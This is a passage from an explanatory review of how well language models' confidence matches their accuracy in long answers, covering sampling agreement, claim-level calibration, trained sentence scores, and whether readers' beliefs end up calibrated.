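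Their remedy is to use one batch of samples to choose the answer and another to measure its share. In the evenly split case, this gives 0.50 on average. They tested the method on five commercial chat models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its calibration error was lower than that of stated confidence in the large majority of model and test combinations. The correction lowers confidence, so it reduces the measured error of an overconfident model but would increase the error of a base model that reasons first. Taking more samples does not help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

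## Confidence in long answers

A long reply can be partly right, so it isn't obvious what a single confidence score for it should refer to. Suppose a model writes a short biography of a little-known chemist and assigns each claim the probability below, and that these probabilities are accurate. Across many biographies with the same pattern, 95% of the first claims are then right, 80% of the second, and so on.

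| Claim | Model's confidence |
|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 0.95 |
| She was born in Vienna | 0.80 |
| She studied in Zurich | 0.70 |
| She moved to London in 1938 | 0.40 |
| She won a national prize in 1951 | 0.30 |

On average, 63% of the biography's claims are right, but if the errors are independent, all of them are right only 6% of the time. Neither figure is the probability that a particular claim is right, such as the claim that its subject won the prize.

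One solution is to score only the final answer. If the model is asked where the chemist was born and goes over her life before concluding "Vienna", the confidence is 0.80 and a mistake about the prize doesn't count. This works only when the question has a definite answer, so it can't be used for a request for a biography.

Researchers can instead split the text into claims and check each one. The biography then gives five confidences and five outcomes, and its calibration error is zero because we assumed that each probability was accurate.

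They can also look at what a reader comes to believe. If the text states all five claims without hedging and the reader trusts it, the reader will give each claim a probability of 1, which is too high by 0.37 on average. The reader is then overconfident even though the model's own probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Writing "possibly in 1951" would help if the reader takes "possibly" to mean about 30%.

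### The final answer after long reasoning

Müller and colleagues compared four measures of confidence on the same long answers to science and maths questions. They collected 685,000 responses from 12 chat and reasoning models. The full benchmark covers up to 20 models, but it includes base models only in the test on option letters.

Five of the eight question sets were multiple choice and three were arithmetic, with 250 questions from each set. On multiple choice, the model reasoned at length about one option at a time and decided whether it was correct. Each model answered every prompt ten times.

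| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes a probability after answering | A few high values dominated, with no relation to accuracy in chat models |
| P(True) | The model judges its own answer | Many models gave nearly every answer a value close to 1 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Each token gets a score for how far its likely alternatives agree in meaning, and the scores are multiplied | Nearly every answer scored close to 0 |
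| Answer agreement | The share of the ten responses that reach the same conclusion | Confidence was close to accuracy |

Claim-conditioned probability fails mostly because the answers are long. Like string probability, it is a product over tokens, so it is close to zero for almost any long answer. Its inventors designed it for single claims, but Müller and colleagues multiplied it over whole answers, so their result is weak evidence of how well it works on a single claim. P(True) doesn't involve such a product, and Müller and colleagues attribute its failure to the same concentration of probability that they had found on option letters.

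On hard questions, agreement among sampled answers has an advantage over a measure that stays near 1. The answers varied more on the graduate-level questions of GPQA and on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, so confidence fell where the models were more likely to be wrong. Stated confidence failed in almost every case, but in OpenAI's gpt-oss models it tracked accuracy somewhat better on these two sets.

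The good calibration of agreement seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that chat models were underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned first. However, Nakkiran and colleagues scored the most common answer, whereas Müller and colleagues scored every response, including those in the minority. Also, about 87% of Müller and colleagues' 685,000 responses were verdicts on a single option. With only two possible verdicts, wrong responses can't spread across many answers as they did on GSM8K. But agreement was also well calibrated on the arithmetic questions, so the two-verdict format can't fully explain the discrepancy.

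The multiple-choice test may also have been easier than it looks, because three quarters of the options were wrong, and wrong options that are easy to reject can lower the average calibration error, as they did in Munot's study.

Müller and colleagues left base models out of this experiment because the models understood the task too poorly. The experiment therefore can't show whether chat training worsened stated confidence and P(True) on long answers, or whether it did unusually little harm to agreement. Base models might have failed on the same measures. Nakkiran and colleagues got base models to produce long reasoning by including five examples in the prompt, so a comparison on final answers is feasible.

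### Confidence in each claim

Calibration on single claims is usually called *atomic calibration*. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tests it in seven chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models wrote about people (Bios), 38 selected topics (LongFact) and things real users had asked chatbots about (WildHallu). GPT-4o split each reply into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. The table shows the ECE of three confidence measures for Qwen2 7B.

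| Measure | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of other sampled replies that support the claim | 0.109 | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| P(True) for the claim by itself | 0.293 | 0.161 | 0.187 |
| A rating from 0 to 10 by the model | 0.415 | 0.035 | 0.082 |

Qwen2's ratings of its own claims appear very well calibrated on LongFact and very poorly calibrated on Bios, although the format is the same. This is probably because it gave similar ratings on both tests, but far fewer of its claims about the people in Bios were correct. If its ratings were constant within each test, its ECE and Brier scores would imply that roughly a third of its claims were right on Bios and well over four fifths on LongFact. These are rough estimates because the ratings did partly distinguish right claims from wrong ones, but the difference in accuracy is large enough to explain most of the difference in ECE.

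Larger models' ratings were much better calibrated on Bios, with an ECE of 0.114 for Qwen2 72B. Agreement hardly changed with size, and its ECE stayed between 0.063 and 0.137 for all seven models on all three tests.

#### Claims that other replies leave out

Agreement on a claim across long answers depends partly on which facts each answer includes. If only four of ten biographies of the same chemist mention Zurich, the claim that she studied there gets a confidence of 0.4, even if the model would say "yes" 95% of the time when asked directly. A biography has room for only some of the facts, so each fact may appear in only some of the samples, much as the probability of a short answer is split among its different wordings.

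*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* also tests a score that ignores replies that don't mention the claim, and calibration was far worse. This version divides the number of supporting replies by the total that support or contradict the claim, and it raised Qwen2 7B's ECE on Bios from 0.109 to 0.417. Presumably replies seldom contradict each other outright, so almost every claim gets a high score. Omission therefore seems to be useful evidence, because a model tends to repeat facts it knows but invent different ones each time.

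Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared simple agreement with several more elaborate methods. One of them turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question repeatedly and measures whether the answers agree. This avoids the problem of omission, but checking whether other full replies support the claim worked as well or better. They also found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, which often contain several claims.

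#### Errors that cancel within a reply

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that models that look well calibrated on whole replies are less well calibrated on individual claims. Averaging explains some of this difference. In that comparison, a reply's confidence can be the average confidence across its claims, and its score is the share of those claims that are true, so overconfidence in some claims cancels out underconfidence in others.

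Suppose the model in the opening example assigned its confidences in reverse order, giving 0.30 to "chemist" and 0.95 to the prize. Its average confidence would still be 0.63, and 63% of its claims would still be right, so its calibration error would be zero on whole biographies but 0.42 on individual claims. A researcher who measured only whole biographies would miss that the model was most confident in its least reliable claims.

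Averaging the agreement scores of a reply's claims is a good way to get a confidence for the whole reply. For Llama 3 8B on Bios, this gave an ECE of 0.056, compared with 0.451 for P(True) applied to the whole reply.

#### Training a model to score its sentences

Stated confidence on long text can improve a great deal with training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained chat models to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. With both numbers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the main part of the reward was based on

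f × log(c) + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)

where c is the stated confidence and f is how factually correct a grader judged the sentence to be. For a given f, this is highest when c equals f.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. Rank correlation measures whether sentences with higher confidence tended to be more accurate. A value of 1 means the confidence and accuracy rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

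| Measure | WildHallu: ECE | WildHallu: rank correlation | Bios: ECE | Bios: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, prompted directly | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| After supervised training | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |

Before this training, the model had a low ECE on WildHallu, but its confidence scores were almost unrelated to which sentences were true. Reinforcement learning made the scores calibrated and informative, and also improved them on Bios, which was not in the training data. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to harm calibration if the reward takes confidence into account.

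Agreement has a much higher ECE here than in the earlier table, but Zhang and colleagues used LUQ, a version that ignores samples that neither support nor contradict the sentence. Ignoring those samples also gave poor results in the atomic calibration study.

All the models in these two experiments had already been through chat training. Zhang and colleagues use "base model" to mean the chat model before they taught it to write scores, so their results are not a comparison of base and chat models in the sense used here.

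### What a reader comes to believe

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of judging long text by its readers' forecasts. It defines a model as calibrated for a given reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts after reading the model's text. The same paragraph can therefore be calibrated for a reader who takes "I believe" to mean 70% but not for one who takes it to mean 95%.

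Band and colleagues tested this by turning trivia questions into requests for a paragraph. For example, a model might have to write about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. A reader then saw the paragraph and the original question, and gave probabilities for the possible answers. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so that these probabilities would depend on the paragraph.

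Llama 2 7B was trained in two steps. First, it generated several paragraphs on each subject, and Claude 2 merged them into one that expressed confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared. If 90% of the samples named the same book, the merged paragraph might give it 90% confidence. Llama was then trained to write such paragraphs directly. Second, reinforcement learning rewarded Llama according to the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader of its paragraphs gave to the right answer.

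The table shows the results with human readers on TriviaQA. The comparison model had learned from rewards for correct answers alone.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Readers' accuracy | Readers' ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Trained on merged paragraphs | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Also rewarded for readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The first model's ECE of 0.404 equals its error rate, as happens when text expresses no doubt and readers believe all of it. The other two models produced a wide range of forecasts that followed accuracy fairly closely, so their low ECE did not come just from making readers moderately confident in everything.

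The trained model also expressed confidence more accurately in biographies, which it wasn't trained to write. The ECE for its claims was 0.266, compared with 0.601 for the model rewarded only for correct answers. Some of the difference came from accuracy, which rose from 40% to 47%. Band and colleagues think accuracy rose because the trained model wrote vaguer claims. "She made an important contribution to chemistry" is easier to get right than the year of a prize, but each counts as one claim.

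The scores in LoVeC are easier for software to use than phrases in the text, but they don't measure what a person concludes from them. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) have the model label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer that drops or softens the unreliable parts. They make the training labels by checking the claims in each step against web search results.

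This raised Qwen3 8B's average score on five tests from 65.6 to 70.6. The score combines the share of supported claims with their number, so it measures factuality rather than calibration. Removing doubtful claims should make a trusting reader wrong less often, but the reader still can't tell which of the remaining claims are doubtful.

### Difficulty, grading and the missing base models

Some of these problems come from the format, since they don't arise when a model answers a multiple-choice question by picking a letter. Multiplying scores over a thousand tokens pushes confidence towards zero, different biographies mention different facts, and unhedged prose hides the model's uncertainty from readers.

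High calibration errors on long text can also come from hard questions. The best model of Band and colleagues wrote paragraphs for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, a set of expert-written biomedical questions. With simulated readers, its ECE was 0.108 on TriviaQA and 0.342 on BioASQ, while accuracy fell from 65% to 39%. The ratings in the atomic calibration study changed even more between tests. Comparing one-word trivia answers with biographies of obscure people would therefore confuse the effect of length with that of difficulty.

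Grading is another source of error, especially for claims. Suppose a model gives every claim a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, but the grader fails to find support for one true claim in ten. Only 81% of the claims will count as correct, so the model will appear to have an ECE of 0.09. That is about as large as the errors the atomic calibration study found for agreement, so imperfect grading could account for a good part of them. Grading error matters less for Müller and colleagues, whose questions have answer keys. In a check on 10,000 responses, three judge models all agreed on 97.7%.

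It remains unclear how chat training affects confidence in long text. The closest to a direct comparison is in an appendix by Band and colleagues, where simulated readers of TriviaQA paragraphs had an ECE of 0.381 with base Llama 2 7B and 0.477 with its chat version. The readers' accuracy was 61.9% and 52.3%, so both ECEs equal the error rates, and the gap between them is weak evidence that chat training harms calibration beyond lowering accuracy. The prompts also differed, because the base model saw eight fact-checked example paragraphs and the chat model saw none. When the examples instead contained expressions of confidence, the base model's ECE fell to 0.257 with almost no change in accuracy. The chat model wasn't tested with those examples, so the difference between the two models may come entirely from their prompts.
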